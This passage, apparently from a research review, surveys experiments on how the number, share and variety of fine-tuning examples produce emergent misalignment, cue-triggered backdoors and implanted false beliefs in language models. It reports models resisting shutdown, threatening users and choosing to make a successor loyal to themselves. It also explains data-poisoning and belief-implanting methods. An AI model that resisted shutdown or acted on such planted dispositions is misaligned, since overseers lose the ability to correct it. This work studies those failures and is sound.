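The most direct test for dispositions is to mix good and bad answers to the same kinds of question. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) did this with the company's GPT-4o model. They generated about 6,000 questions in each of eight areas, including health, law, personal finance and car maintenance, and three answers to each question: one correct, one obviously wrong and one subtly wrong. After fine-tuning, they tested the models on 44 prompts, most unrelated to the training topic, and counted answers that showed malicious intent or promoted illegal or unethical acts.

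In every area, models trained only on wrong answers became broadly misaligned, and models trained only on correct answers did not. When Wang and colleagues mixed wrong and correct answers, whether broad misalignment appeared depended on the fraction that were wrong. This is the direction the toy model predicts, because a question about car brakes contains no sign of whether its training answer will be right or wrong.

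*How Much of Your Data Can Suck?* (2025) reports a similar rise in GPT-4o. With only 10 percent of the fine-tuning data incorrect, the model's technical performance and safety were markedly worse than before fine-tuning. Harmful answers became more common as the incorrect share grew, and the model became severely unreliable once less than half of the data was correct. From the toy model, we would expect a gradual increase with no special threshold at one half.

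Neither result separates the share from the count, because in a dataset of fixed size, a larger share of bad answers also means more of them. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) separated the two for a planted preference without a trigger and found that its strength depended on the share. Mixing 2,000 target examples with 3,000 clean ones had as strong an effect as mixing 4,000 with 6,000.

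The order of training can matter more than the share. Wang and colleagues took a model that had become misaligned through training on insecure code and trained it further on benign examples. After 200 of these, the misalignment disappeared from their tests. The insecure code dataset has about 6,000 examples, so the benign ones made up only about 3 percent of the combined total. If the model had learned the overall mixture, the benign examples would have made almost no difference. Training gives recent examples extra weight, and a good disposition may be easy to restore because the original model already had it.

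### Insecure code mixed with harmless chat

If this explanation is right, background data that looks different from the target data should do little to counteract bad behavior on prompts that resemble the target examples. Harmless conversation, for example, should counteract it mainly on conversational prompts. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) tested such mixtures in *Conditional misalignment*. Their target examples were programming requests that the assistant answers with insecure code, without any warning. Their background data consisted of ordinary requests from a public dataset of helpful conversations, with answers generated by GPT-4.1. They fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on mixtures with different fractions of insecure code, usually three times per mixture.

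They then asked each model eight open-ended questions, such as how to make a quick buck, and sampled 100 answers to each. They asked each question both on its own and with an instruction to write the answer as a Python string. Python is a programming language, so the instruction made the prompts resemble the training examples, although the questions still had nothing to do with code.

| Insecure code in the mixture | GPT-4o, ordinary questions | GPT-4.1, ordinary questions | GPT-4o, with coding cue | GPT-4.1, with coding cue |
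|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | at most 0.4% | at most 2.1% | 22.3% | 31.2% |
| 90% | at most 0.4% | at most 2.1% | 25.0% | 43.3% |

The numbers are rates of misaligned answers, averaged over the eight questions. On ordinary questions, the rate stayed within these limits for every mixture with up to 90 percent insecure code. With the coding cue, the rate rose with the share of insecure code, and Dubiński and colleagues found some misalignment even at 5 percent.

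The result on ordinary questions is hard to reconcile with a model that learns the overall mixture. In earlier work, GPT-4o trained only on insecure code gave misaligned answers to about 20 percent of such questions. If harmless chat diluted this effect in proportion to its share, a mixture with 90 percent insecure code should give about 18 percent. The measured rate was at most 0.4 percent, so the small amount of harmless chat removed nearly all of the misalignment that an ordinary test would detect.

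The share that matters may be the share among similar training examples. Whether insecure code makes up 20 or 90 percent of the dataset, nearly all the examples that resemble an ordinary question are harmless, and nearly all those that resemble a coding task are insecure. This would explain why both rates change little with the overall share. A 4.5-fold increase in the share of insecure code raised the rate with the coding cue by about an eighth in GPT-4o and by two-fifths in GPT-4.1. This is much closer to a backdoor that has already reached its ceiling than to a proportional effect. But the experiment doesn't show how the rate would change if the number of insecure examples stayed constant while the harmless data grew.

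It also helps explain why 10 percent bad data did obvious harm in *How Much of Your Data Can Suck?*, while 90 percent did almost none on the ordinary questions here. A model can easily learn to behave differently on code and on conversation, but it has no such way to separate right from wrong answers to similar questions. The comparison is loose because the studies used different data and tests. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) warns that the reported rate of misalignment depends on the fine-tuning dataset, the model and the training setup, and that results also depend on the choice of grader. Wang and colleagues, for instance, used a stricter automatic grader than the original study of emergent misalignment.

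Some results fit neither version of the explanation. In the toy model, extra target data can never weaken the behavior, but when Dubiński and colleagues looked at questions individually, the misalignment rate with the coding cue sometimes peaked at an intermediate share of insecure code and then fell. This happened when they offered to grant GPT-4o one wish. To check that the pattern was not noise, they trained six models at each of three shares, and the confidence intervals at the peak and the trough did not overlap.

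### A disposition that turns into a backdoor

In the insecure-code experiment, the two kinds of data differed in both topic and format. Dubiński and colleagues also built a dataset in which both kinds were recipes and looked alike. The recipes contained a poisonous ingredient whenever the dish included fish or seafood. They trained models on mixtures with 10, 20 or 30 percent poisonous recipes, then asked the eight questions both in their usual form and with a maritime theme.

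With 20 percent poisonous recipes in its training data, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to 8.7 percent of prompts about being bored on a fishing trip and 4.3 percent of prompts about making a quick buck in the maritime industry. It gave none to the ordinary versions of those prompts. No harmless recipe involved fish, so the harmless data never trained against the behavior in that setting. The difference was less clear in GPT-4.1. The main text of *Conditional misalignment* reports no misaligned answers to ordinary prompts for any mixture, but its appendix describes misaligned answers to several ordinary prompts in GPT-4.1 with only 10 percent poisonous recipes, and more at higher shares.

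These models have learned what is very like a backdoor, though nobody planted a trigger. When the cue is present, they still give harmful advice and extreme opinions on a broad range of subjects unrelated to code or fish. Dubiński and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning on bad examples causes both a general shift in behavior and a shift tied to features of the training context, and that harmless data mainly removes the general one. Whether a set of target examples produces a disposition or a backdoor therefore depends partly on the background data.

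In earlier work, Betley and colleagues deliberately linked a behavior to a cue. Their dataset contains 90 answers that match Adolf Hitler's biography, all to questions with the same unusual formatting instruction, and 3,000 ordinary examples. After training on it, GPT-4.1 identified itself as Hitler in 31 percent of answers when prompts contained the formatting instruction, and 11 percent of its answers to the eight questions were misaligned. Without the instruction, it behaved normally. Ninety unique examples, each seen seven times for a total of 630 exposures, were enough to cause a fairly broad change in behavior that depended on the cue. Since the amount of ordinary data was fixed, the result doesn't show whether the count or the share was decisive.

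The prediction that harmless data won't counteract behavior behind a cue fails when the harmless data comes last. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on insecure code alone and then on 10,000 examples of harmless chat. The model then gave almost no misaligned answers to ordinary questions, and only 0.41 percent of its answers with the coding cue were misaligned. That rate was far below the 22.3 percent produced by a mixture with 20 percent insecure code, even though insecure code made up about 37 percent of all the fine-tuning examples in the two-stage training.

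The chat examples contained no coding cue, so they must have weakened the behavior through forgetting or through generalization from other prompts. Souly and colleagues saw a similar effect when all their poisoned examples came first. In a mixture, new target examples keep reinforcing the behavior until training ends.

### General damage and the poison rate

Poisoned text can also make a model slightly worse at predicting ordinary text. All the clean data counteracts this damage, so if the explanation is right, the damage should depend on the share of poisoned data. To measure it, Halder and colleagues pretrained models of 135 million to 1.29 billion parameters on web text with different fractions of poisoned tokens. The poisoned examples contained a trigger followed by random characters or French text. They compared each model's perplexity on clean text with that of an unpoisoned model of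 the same size and training length, but did not measure whether the backdoor worked.

The relative increase in perplexity, Δ, roughly followed a power law,

Δ ≈ *Cε*^*a*

where *ε* is the poison rate, the fraction of tokens that are poisoned, and *C* and *a* are fitted constants. A power law means that halving the poison rate always divides the damage by the same factor, 2^*a*. The surprise for Halder and colleagues was that *a* was not a whole number, because simple theories predict that it should be exactly 2.

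A model with a single parameter *θ* shows why. Let its loss on clean data be *θ*²/2, which is lowest at *θ* = 0, and its loss on poisoned data be (*θ* − 1)²/2, which is lowest at *θ* = 1. Training on the mixture minimizes

(1 − *ε*)*θ*²/2 + *ε*(*θ* − 1)²/2

The minimum is at *θ* = *ε*, so the parameter moves in proportion to the poison rate. The clean loss rises by only *ε*²/2, because its curve is flat at its lowest point. With 1 percent poison the clean loss rises by 0.00005, and with 2 percent it rises by four times as much.

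Halder and colleagues prove that this holds much more generally. If the loss functions are analytic, meaning smooth enough to be written as power series, and the clean model sits at a proper minimum, then the damage is also a power series in *ε*, with only whole-number powers. The first power drops out because the loss is flat at the minimum, so *ε*² is normally the largest term left. An exact fractional power therefore requires something that is not analytic.

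They propose a heavy tail as the candidate explanation, meaning that rare examples carry a substantial part of what there is to learn. In this account, a cutoff *τ* limits how much influence any one example can have. Raising the cutoff lets the model learn more from rare clean examples, so the error from limiting their influence falls in proportion to *τ*^(−*β*). But the error from the poison grows in proportion to *ετ*^*γ*. The two errors balance when *τ* = *ε*^(−1/(*β*+*γ*)). Damage is proportional to the square of the error, so at this cutoff it is proportional to *ε*^(2*β*/(*β*+*γ*)). If *β* and *γ* are both 1, the damage is proportional to *ε*. As the tail gets lighter, *β* grows and the exponent moves back toward 2.

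They also analyze a regression model in which each example informs only one of many parameters. If each parameter has only a few clean examples, a single poisoned one can dominate it, and the poison rate *ε* determines how many parameters this happens to. If each parameter has plenty of clean examples, the poison reaches all of them but is diluted in each. The damage scales with a different power of *ε* in each case. For one choice of tail, cutting the poison rate tenfold cuts the damage about threefold when clean data is scarce and tenfold when it is ample. This is close to the distinction between unopposed and opposed examples, although the outcome is general damage rather than a planted behavior.

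The link between the theory and language models is still a hypothesis. Halder and colleagues suggest that training length acts as the cutoff, and they have to assume that their runs were about long enough for the two errors to balance. A fitted fractional exponent is also weaker evidence than an exact one. Over a limited range of poison rates, the sum of a term in *ε* and a term in *ε*² can look much like a single power of *ε* with an exponent between 1 and 2, and the *ε* term can appear simply because training stopped before reaching the minimum. The share also doesn't determine the damage by itself, since both *C* and *a* changed with model size and during training.

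The same poisoned documents could have one effect that depends on their count and another that depends on their share of the training data. In Souly and colleagues' main experiment, 250 documents were enough to plant a backdoor even as their share fell about 22-fold. If general damage followed a power law with the same *C* for every model, the damage would have fallen 22-fold with an exponent of 1 and about 480-fold with an exponent of 2. Nobody has tested this at such low rates. Halder and colleagues used much larger fractions of poison than backdoor studies do, and caution that their law may not extend to arbitrarily small fractions.

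## Do broad dispositions need many varied examples?

The mixture experiments varied how much of the training data was harmful, but they did not show whether a broad disposition needs many different harmful examples or only a lot of training on a few. Betley and colleagues tested this in the study that first described emergent misalignment (2025). They fine-tuned models on subsets of their insecure-code dataset, running more epochs (passes through the data) on the smaller subsets so that every model trained for the same number of steps. The models that saw fewer unique examples were less misaligned.

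A single pass over a smaller subset would have reduced both the number of different examples and the amount of training, which matters by itself. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, fine-tuned several models on narrow harmful datasets and found that misalignment usually rose as training loss fell. A model trained on 600 examples once will normally finish with a higher loss than one trained on 6,000 once, so it would probably be less misaligned even if variety made no difference. Training on each of the 600 examples ten times brings the total back up to 6,000 exposures.

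A model that keeps seeing the same examples can memorize the answers, which often brings its training loss below that of a model that reads many examples once. Yet the small repeated subsets produced less misalignment, when they should have produced more if misalignment depended only on training loss. This suggests that a model can lower its loss on a repeated example in ways that do not carry over to other prompts.

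One more measurement would make such a result easier to interpret. *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?* (2026) compares how often fine-tuned models show a persona, such as unsafe or sycophantic, inside and outside the domain of the training data. If *p* is the rate inside and *q* the rate outside, the two often follow

Φ⁻¹(*q*) = *a* + *b*Φ⁻¹(*p*)

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution's cumulative function, and *a* and *b* are fitted constants. If *a* were −1 and *b* were 1, a rate of 50 percent inside the domain would go with 16 percent outside, and 84 percent inside with 50 percent outside. A drop in broad misalignment could therefore mean only that the model had learned the narrow behavior less well. If the broad rate falls below the line, less variety has made the behavior spread less. The slope *b* also depends on the training method. For the unsafe persona, it was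 steeper when fine-tuning changed only the model's earlier layers, while for sycophancy the two rates stayed nearly equal whichever layers changed.

Training on fewer unique examples also doesn't separate the effects of diversity and number, because a random subset of a dataset usually contains fewer kinds of example. To separate them, researchers have to keep the number of examples the same and change only how much the examples differ.

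### Varying diversity within a fixed budget

Zhang, Wang and Charton (2024), in *Instruction Diversity Drives Generalization To Unseen Tasks*, trained small language models from scratch on an artificial task. Each example gives a rule, such as "replace *ab* with *xyz*", and a string of letters to apply it to. The researchers gave each model a million examples but varied the number of distinct rules, so a model with 100 rules got 10,000 examples of each, and a model with 100,000 rules got ten. Then they tested the models on rules that were not in the training data.

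Models trained on fewer than 300 rules never generalized to new ones, while models trained on 1,000 or more always did, even when each rule appeared only a handful of times. The change came abruptly at around 400 rules. When some rules did not apply to their string, so that the right answer was to copy it unchanged, models trained on only a few rules copied every string.

The variety of rules mattered as well as their number. In another experiment, Zhang and colleagues restricted the rules to strings with a fixed structure: repeated letters (*aaabbbccc*), repeated patterns (*abcabc*) or patterns followed by their mirror image. A model trained on one structure could apply new rules of the same kind, but its accuracy on less restricted rules was zero. Combining repeated letters with repeated patterns did not help, but combining all three structures did, provided there were more than 500 rules.

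They also varied how many times the text to be replaced appeared in each training string, then tested the models on strings where it appeared 1 to 20 times.

| Appearances in each training string | 200 rules | 500 rules | 1,000 rules | 2,000 rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 0% | 41% | 71% |
| 10 | 0% | 0% | 71% | 88% |
| 20 | 0% | 7% | 28% | 73% |
| A mixture of 1, 5, 10, 15 and 20 | 0% | 62% | 94% | 94% |

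With 500 rules, varying the number of appearances raised accuracy from near zero to 62 percent, but with 200 rules it made no difference. Diversity of one kind can partly make up for a shortage of another, so a threshold of 400 or 1,000 rules applies only when the rest of the data stays the same.

*Only-IF* (2024) later used the same task and the same total of a million examples, and again found that models trained on more than 1,000 distinct instructions generalized well. When the training data included rules that did not apply, about 400 instructions were enough, and above that number the proportion of such rules made little difference. This is closer to a repetition of the original experiment than to an independent test. Zhang and colleagues also tested a pretrained model, Llama-2 with 7 billion parameters, on a harder task that combined replacing a word with encrypting it. With 40,000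 training examples in total, it too generalized better when it had seen more distinct instructions.

These experiments show why repeated examples might fail to produce a broad behavior. A model can fit training data containing only a few rules by learning a separate response to each, but when there are thousands, learning the general procedure may be easier. However, the small models had to learn the procedure from scratch, while a large pretrained model can already write harmful text before fine-tuning on insecure code, so we can infer little about misalignment from the numerical thresholds.

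### Implanting beliefs with synthetic documents

Researchers have separately varied the number, repetition and diversity of training examples when teaching large models false facts. In *synthetic document fine-tuning*, one language model writes articles, textbook passages and other texts that treat an invented claim as true, and researchers train a second model on them. In this literature, the second model has an implanted belief if it answers and acts as though the claim were true. Such a belief is narrower than a disposition. A false claim about baking temperatures can affect the model's recipes, the oven software it writes and its estimates of a bakery's repair costs, but should not affect its political opinions.

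Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, trained Llama 3.3 70B on 500, 2,000, 10,000 or 40,000 documents about a single claim. Beliefs typically emerged between 2,000 and 10,000 documents, or 1 to 5 million tokens. After 10,000 documents, models trained on the more plausible claims usually answered direct questions consistently with them. For claims that contradicted basic knowledge, such as that gravity follows an inverse cube law, more documents continued to strengthen the belief.

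This range is much higher than the 250 documents that planted a gibberish backdoor, but training length increased along with the number of documents. At eight documents per training step, one pass over 2,000 documents takes 250 steps and one pass over 40,000 takes 5,000. Slocum and colleagues therefore ran a second experiment that kept the number of steps fixed and repeated smaller sets of documents. For the more plausible claims, using far fewer unique documents did not weaken the belief. The minimum of 2,000 to 10,000 documents for those claims therefore probably reflects the amount of training needed more than the number of different documents needed.

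Implausible claims were different. For one of them, the share of the model's open-ended answers that agreed with the claim fell from 80 to 50 percent when training used 2,000 unique documents instead of 40,000 for the same number of steps. Each of the 2,000 documents would have appeared about 20 times. Repetition apparently could not replace new documents when the model had strong existing knowledge to overcome.

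The third experiment is the most relevant to broad behavior. Slocum and colleagues kept the total at 40,000 documents and varied the number of distinct prompts used to generate them. In the least varied set, every text was a paraphrase of one description of the claim. These paraphrases were enough to teach the model the claim, and more diversity barely affected its answers to direct questions about it. But diversity greatly improved performance on tests of whether the model applied the claim to related matters.

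Diversity in this experiment meant different document types and different ideas for what to write about. Slocum and colleagues also edited documents to cite famous institutions, invented ones or none, but this made no difference to the belief. Making each document state the claim more directly and agree more closely with the others helped a great deal. Later researchers have continued to use large sets. For each of 25 facts, *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) trained a model for one epoch on 10,000 documents. The researchers chose that number, and their use of it doesn't show that fewer documents would have failed.

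### Pretraining documents about AI behavior

In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) studied something closer to a disposition, namely whether training on text about badly behaved AI systems makes a model more likely to choose bad behavior. They pretrained 6.9-billion-parameter models on 550 billion tokens and tested them on scenarios that offered an AI assistant an aligned and a misaligned action. In one scenario, the assistant designs its successor and can make it loyal either to the developers' goals or to the assistant's own.

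For 2,671 of these scenarios, the researchers generated about 2,800 documents each in which an AI took the aligned action and about as many in which it took the misaligned one, or roughly 7.5 million documents of each kind. They added one kind or the other to the training data, where it made up about 1 percent of the tokens. They wrote no documents for another 1,503 scenarios, which they used to test whether the effect spread. They trained another model on data with most discussion of AI filtered out, which meant replacing about 9 percent of the pretraining corpus.

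| Training data | Misaligned choices, scenarios with matching documents | Misaligned choices, held-out scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Misaligned documents added | 51% | 40% |
| Aligned documents added | 9% | 6% |

The aligned documents had a large effect that extended to the held-out scenarios, while an equally large and varied set of misaligned documents had almost no effect. Random choice between two actions would give 50 percent, so the 51 percent after training on misaligned documents shows no preference for misaligned actions. The strength of a disposition therefore depends on what the target examples teach and what the model would do without them, as well as on their number and diversity.

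The size of the document set does not show that a disposition needs millions of documents, because Tice and colleagues tested only one amount in this comparison and did not report how the effect changes with fewer documents or fewer scenarios. They found that adding documents only in the last tenth of training captured most of the benefit, so the full amount was probably more than necessary. The held-out scenarios were also fairly similar to the others, since the same language model wrote both sets from texts on AI safety and both used the same two-option format. The reduction from 40 to 6 percent on the held-out scenarios is therefore weaker evidence of a general change in character than the same reduction in open-ended conversation would be.

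The effect survived further training. After all the models went through the same post-training and received a standard instruction to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on aligned documents chose the misaligned action in 9 percent of matched scenarios, compared with 34 percent for the unfiltered model. The model trained on misaligned documents also chose the misaligned action less often than the unfiltered model, even though its early training data favored misalignment. The direction of a pretraining effect can therefore reverse by the time developers release a model.

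### What has to vary?

In the experiments above, diversity meant variety in rules, document types or scenarios. To predict which kind matters for a disposition, we need to know what makes a behavior spread from one prompt to another. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) propose that spread between prompts depends on how similarly the original model represents them internally.

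When a language model processes a prompt, each layer represents it as a long list of numbers, its activations. Li and colleagues recorded the activations for every training prompt before fine-tuning and averaged them to get a central point, *μ*. If *x* is the activation vector for a test prompt, its distance from the training data is

*d* = 1 − (*x* · *μ*) / (|*x*| |*μ*|)

The fraction is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors, so *d* is zero when they point the same way and grows as the angle widens. The researchers then fine-tuned the model on a harmful dataset and had another language model rate its answers to 822 user prompts from 0 (harmless) to 100 (clearly evil).

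Answers were less harmful the farther the prompt was from the training data. Across 12 combinations of model and dataset, the average rank correlation between distance and harmfulness was −0.73, compared with −0.07 before fine-tuning. A correlation of −1 would mean that harmfulness always fell as distance grew. This suggests that emergent misalignment is broad but uneven, and strongest on prompts that the original model already represents similarly to the training prompts.

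Li and colleagues grouped prompts at similar distances, up to 20 at a time, and averaged the scores in each group before calculating the correlation, so it would be weaker for individual prompts. They also reported the layer that gave the best result for each model, although many other layers showed the same pattern. For three datasets of bad advice, open-ended prompts tended to be closer to the training data. Such prompts also leave more room for a harmful answer, which could explain part of the trend. For insecure code, there was no strong relationship of this kind between open-endedness and distance.

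If distance matters, a useful form of diversity would put training examples near more of the prompts where the behavior might appear. The experiment did not test this, because it varied the test prompts but did not change any training set. Distance from the average would also be a poor measure for a very diverse set. If half the examples were medical questions and half were programming tasks, the average could be far from both.

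Li and colleagues changed the format of training examples while keeping the content the same. They rewrote bad medical advice and unpopular aesthetic preferences as programming tasks, in which the harmful or odd answer became the output of a function. They also rewrote insecure code as conversational advice. Across the models and datasets they tested, changing the format lowered the rate of misaligned answers by an average of 52.5 percent.

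The paper is inconsistent about the insecure code, however. According to its introduction, the advice format produces more misalignment, but the results caption reports drops in both directions. The evidence is clearer for the two datasets that began as advice or chat. The reduction fits the distance account, because a programming task is less like the open-ended test questions. It also fits the earlier finding that insecure code mixed with chat caused misalignment mainly when the prompt contained a coding cue.

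Prompts differ in task as well as in format and topic. In *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026) separated topic from task by building twelve datasets with 4,100 training prompts each, one for every combination of three topics (medicine, finance and sport) and four tasks (advice, tutoring, critique and summarization). They fine-tuned a model on the harmful answers in one dataset and tested it on all twelve.

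Misalignment was usually strongest on the task the model had trained on, and it varied much less between topics. A model fine-tuned on harmful tutoring was far more misaligned on tutoring prompts than one fine-tuned on harmful critiques. Advice and tutoring transferred strongly to each other, possibly because both let the model tell the user what to do. Askin and colleagues found the same pattern in an artificial language where they could set the similarity of topics and tasks exactly. The behavior spread much less when the task changed, even between similar topics.

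This suggests that 4,000 harmful answers on medicine, finance and sport would add little diversity if they were all advice, and that a mixture of advice, critique and summarization might spread the behavior further. Askin and colleagues did not train on such mixtures, so the prediction is untested. It may also not apply to removing misalignment. When they fine-tuned misaligned models on good answers, most of the twelve datasets brought the misalignment close to zero, regardless of the task that had caused it.

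A small amount of good data can look more powerful than it is, though. In *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), a few aligned examples at first seemed to erase misalignment almost immediately, but much of this effect came from a difference in response length. When the researchers evened out the lengths while preserving the meaning, they could repeatedly make the models misaligned and then aligned again. This does not overturn the result from Wang and colleagues, who restored GPT-4o with 200 benign examples in a different setup. But it is a reason to check superficial features before attributing a change to the number of examples.

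### Small sets with broad effects

Several studies have produced broad changes with few examples. In one of the earliest, Qi and colleagues (2023) found that fine-tuning on a small number of harmful examples could make a model comply with harmful requests in general, and that even ordinary, harmless data could weaken its safety somewhat. He and colleagues (2024), whose work Wang and colleagues describe, selected a small number of examples from a much larger harmless dataset to damage safety as much as possible.

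Refusals may be easy to remove because models often comply with harmful requests until developers train them to refuse, so a few examples of compliance only have to restore an old behavior. If so, the loss of refusals is a poor guide to how many examples a model needs to learn a disposition it has never had.

Good dispositions can generalize from small sets too. In *Personas as a Way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models* (2023), researchers fine-tuned the language model Alpaca on truthful answers from TruthfulQA, a collection of questions that invite common misconceptions. Training on 20 percent of the data worked as well on unseen questions as training on 80 percent. They argue that the model already represents something like a truthful persona, and that fine-tuning mainly makes it the default. If so, the examples only have to identify the persona, and extra ones add little after that.

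Training on individually harmless examples can also change a model's behavior broadly, which Betley and colleagues (December 2025) call weird generalization. They fine-tuned models on outdated names for birds, and the models then answered unrelated questions as though they lived in the nineteenth century. Their 90 answers matching Adolf Hitler's biography, described above, worked in a similar way, since each detail fits many people but together they fit only Hitler.

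A calculation with invented numbers shows why varied examples would help here. Suppose that the initial odds of a particular persona are one to a million, and that each training answer is three times as likely to come from that persona as from anyone else. After *n* independent answers, the odds are

10⁻⁶ × 3ⁿ

The odds pass even at the thirteenth answer and reach about 3,500 to 1 at the twentieth. Repeating an answer doesn't change them, because it rules out no further alternatives. This is only an analogy, since real fine-tuning does respond to repetition, but it shows how a broad behavior could need different examples without needing very many.

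Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues (2026), in *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects*, searched automatically for small sets of this kind. They chose eight behaviors, including a nineteenth-century persona, resisting shutdown, acting distressed and threatening the user. For each, they looked for sets of about 150 ordinary-looking prompts and answers that would make a 1.7-billion-parameter model show the behavior more often. The search tried many descriptions of possible datasets, kept the most effective and altered them to make new candidates. Other methods rewrote or filtered existing data.

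The researchers kept 6,575 datasets that raised the target behavior above its normal rate. One consists of everyday questions unrelated to distress, yet a model fine-tuned on it responds to criticism with repetitive apologies. Of all the datasets, 72 percent raised the behavior not only in the model used in the search but also in each of five others, with up to 14 billion parameters. Among the datasets for the nineteenth-century persona, 85 percent did.

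These results show that small sets can affect many kinds of behavior, but the effects are often slight. A dataset qualified if the target behavior rose above the uncertainty range around its normal rate and appeared in at least three test answers. Ye and colleagues call many of the resulting rates modest, and they could not reproduce some datasets' effects when they fine-tuned the model again. When the best results are selected from thousands of noisy ones, some are likely to be due to chance. The transfer to other models is better evidence, since chance would rarely produce the same effect in five more models.

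Most of the datasets also induced more than one behavior. Two-thirds of a sample of 64 datasets increased the model's resistance to shutdown. Ye and colleagues suspect that fine-tuning made the model more willing to engage with the shutdown prompts, which it had previously answered with disclaimers or standard refusals. Some apparent dispositions may therefore come from a general weakening of earlier training, which many different small datasets could cause, rather than from anything specific in the 150 examples.

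### Enough examples for what?

Dispositions don't always need many examples. About 150 examples can shift some behaviors, and a small set can also remove refusals. Emergent misalignment doesn't require the original 6,000 insecure-code examples. The harmful datasets in *Semantic Containment as a Fundamental Property of Emergent Misalignment* (2026) contained 1,089 to 1,247 examples, and models trained on such data gave harmful answers on subjects as distant as relationships and politics.

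The claim about variety has better support. For insecure code, the number of unique examples mattered when the number of training steps was held fixed. Varied documents also made an implanted claim affect more of the model's behavior than paraphrases did, though both taught the claim equally well. The most likely reason is that fewer narrow responses fit a varied set of examples than a narrow one. A persona that the model already represents can be an exception, because a few well-chosen examples may be enough to single it out. Examples also differ in their influence, which a count doesn't measure. In *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, deleting one selection of harmful examples lowered misalignment slightly, while deleting another of the same size raised it by 10 points.

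These results don't show that dispositions are as easy to plant as backdoors. Ye and colleagues fine-tuned on their 150 examples alone, and Slocum and colleagues mixed in only one ordinary web document for each document about a false claim. The answers about Hitler had a broad effect only when a formatting cue was present. Tice and colleagues changed a disposition within a large pretraining corpus, but they used millions of documents. No experiment here shows a few hundred examples producing a broad disposition without a cue when mixed with about as much other training data as the 250 documents that planted a backdoor.

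## If a few hundred examples are enough, is any particular small set responsible?

A few hundred examples can produce a broad disposition when a model trains on little else, but this doesn't show that some particular few hundred were responsible in a larger dataset. Testing that requires removing examples and retraining. Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues at EleutherAI did this in *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (September 2026). They also trained models on small selections from the same data, so their results bear on both sufficiency and necessity.

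### Scoring 5,900 pieces of bad advice

The EleutherAI researchers used the wrong answers about careers, education and car maintenance that Wang and colleagues had generated. For each subject, they set aside 100 examples for testing and trained on the other 5,900. Most experiments used OLMo 3 7B, an open 7-billion-parameter model that already followed instructions. They fine-tuned it with LoRA, a method that leaves the original parameters unchanged and trains a small number of added ones. One pass through the data in batches of 16 took about 369 updates.

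They then asked each model 44 questions, ten times each, and had another language model rate every answer from 0 (totally misaligned) to 9 (totally aligned). They counted answers rated below 3 as misaligned. Fewer than 5 percent of the original model's answers were misaligned, compared with about 45 percent for the model trained on all the bad career advice.

The leave-one-out method would have taken 5,901 training runs, so the researchers computed influence scores instead. They started with the model trained on all the bad advice and sampled ten answers to each test question. They weighted each answer by the average rating for its question minus the answer's own rating. If the average was 5, an answer rated 2 got a weight of 3 and an answer rated 8 got a weight of −3. They then computed the gradient for each answer, which is the direction to move the parameters to make that answer more likely.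 The weighted sum of these gradients is a single direction *b*, and moving the parameters along it makes misaligned answers more likely and aligned ones less likely.

Every training example also pushes the parameters in some direction, *gᵢ*. In the simplest version, the influence score of example *i* is the cosine of the angle between the two directions:

scoreᵢ = (*b* · *gᵢ*) / (|*b*| |*gᵢ*|)

A score near 1 means that training on the example pushes the model toward misaligned answers, and a negative score means it pushes the model away from them. Because the weights compare answers to the same question, features that all the answers share, such as being in English, largely cancel out. A version that needs more compute uses EK-FAC, an approximation to the curvature of the training loss, to emphasize directions in which changing the model's parameters raises the loss on the rest of the data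 least. The two versions gave similar results.

The scores are only estimates, so the researchers tested them by retraining. For each selection of data, they trained twelve models, combining four random starting points with three orderings of the examples. They had computed the scores from the same questions they later used for testing, which could have made the method look better than it was. But scores computed from half the questions worked equally well on the full set.

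### Removing a fifth of the data

For career advice, the researchers deleted 1,180 examples (20 percent) in several ways. They compared the influence scores with WildGuard, an existing classifier that estimates how harmful a text is.

| Examples deleted | Misaligned answers after retraining |
|---|---|
| None | about 45% |
| Random 20% | about 45% |
| Most influential 20% | about 40% |
| Least influential 20% | almost 55% |
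| 20% that WildGuard rated most harmful | about 45% |
| 20% that WildGuard rated least harmful | about 47% |

Deleting the most influential examples reduced misalignment more than deleting random ones, so the influence scores are informative. But the five-point drop left most of the misalignment in place, and 1,180 examples is already a lot to call a small set.

Deleting data also shortened training from about 369 updates to 295. When the researchers repeated some of the remaining examples to restore the original number of updates, the results barely changed.

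Deleting the least influential examples had the larger effect, raising misalignment by almost ten points. These examples were also bad advice, and WildGuard classified all of them as harmful. Yet including them kept the misalignment rate lower, perhaps because they took the place of worse advice in training. A harmful example can therefore leave the model less misaligned than a typical example from the same dataset would.

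### Training on one example in twenty

Keeping only a small part of the same dataset gave very different results from deleting a small part. Training on a random 5 percent, about 295 examples, led to a slightly higher misalignment rate than training on all 5,900. When researchers selected the 5 percent by influence instead, one selection led to a misalignment rate of up to 60 percent and another to only about 20 percent.

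A single pass over 1% of the data, or 59 examples, produced little misalignment. So little training could explain this by itself. With batches of 16, one pass over 59 examples makes only four updates, and the learning rate was supposed to rise from zero over the first ten. If the researchers kept that schedule, these models never reached the full learning rate.

Another version of the experiment repeated the examples so that every model made about as many updates as on the full dataset. A model trained on 59 examples would then have read each of them about 100 times. Training this way on the most influential 1 percent recovered most of the misalignment, while training on the least influential 1 percent barely raised it. So whether 59 examples are enough to produce most of the misalignment depends on which examples they are.

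Training on low-influence examples also taught the narrow behavior, giving bad career advice, less well. When the researchers kept only the least influential 20 percent, the rate of bad career advice fell from about 95 percent to slightly below 80. *Emergent and Subliminal Misalignment Through the Lens of Data-Mediated Transfer* (2026) also reports that misalignment appears more readily when the model has learned the target behavior more reliably. The influence scores may therefore partly measure how well an example teaches bad career advice, rather than anything that specifically makes the behavior spread to other areas.

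### A gradient of influence

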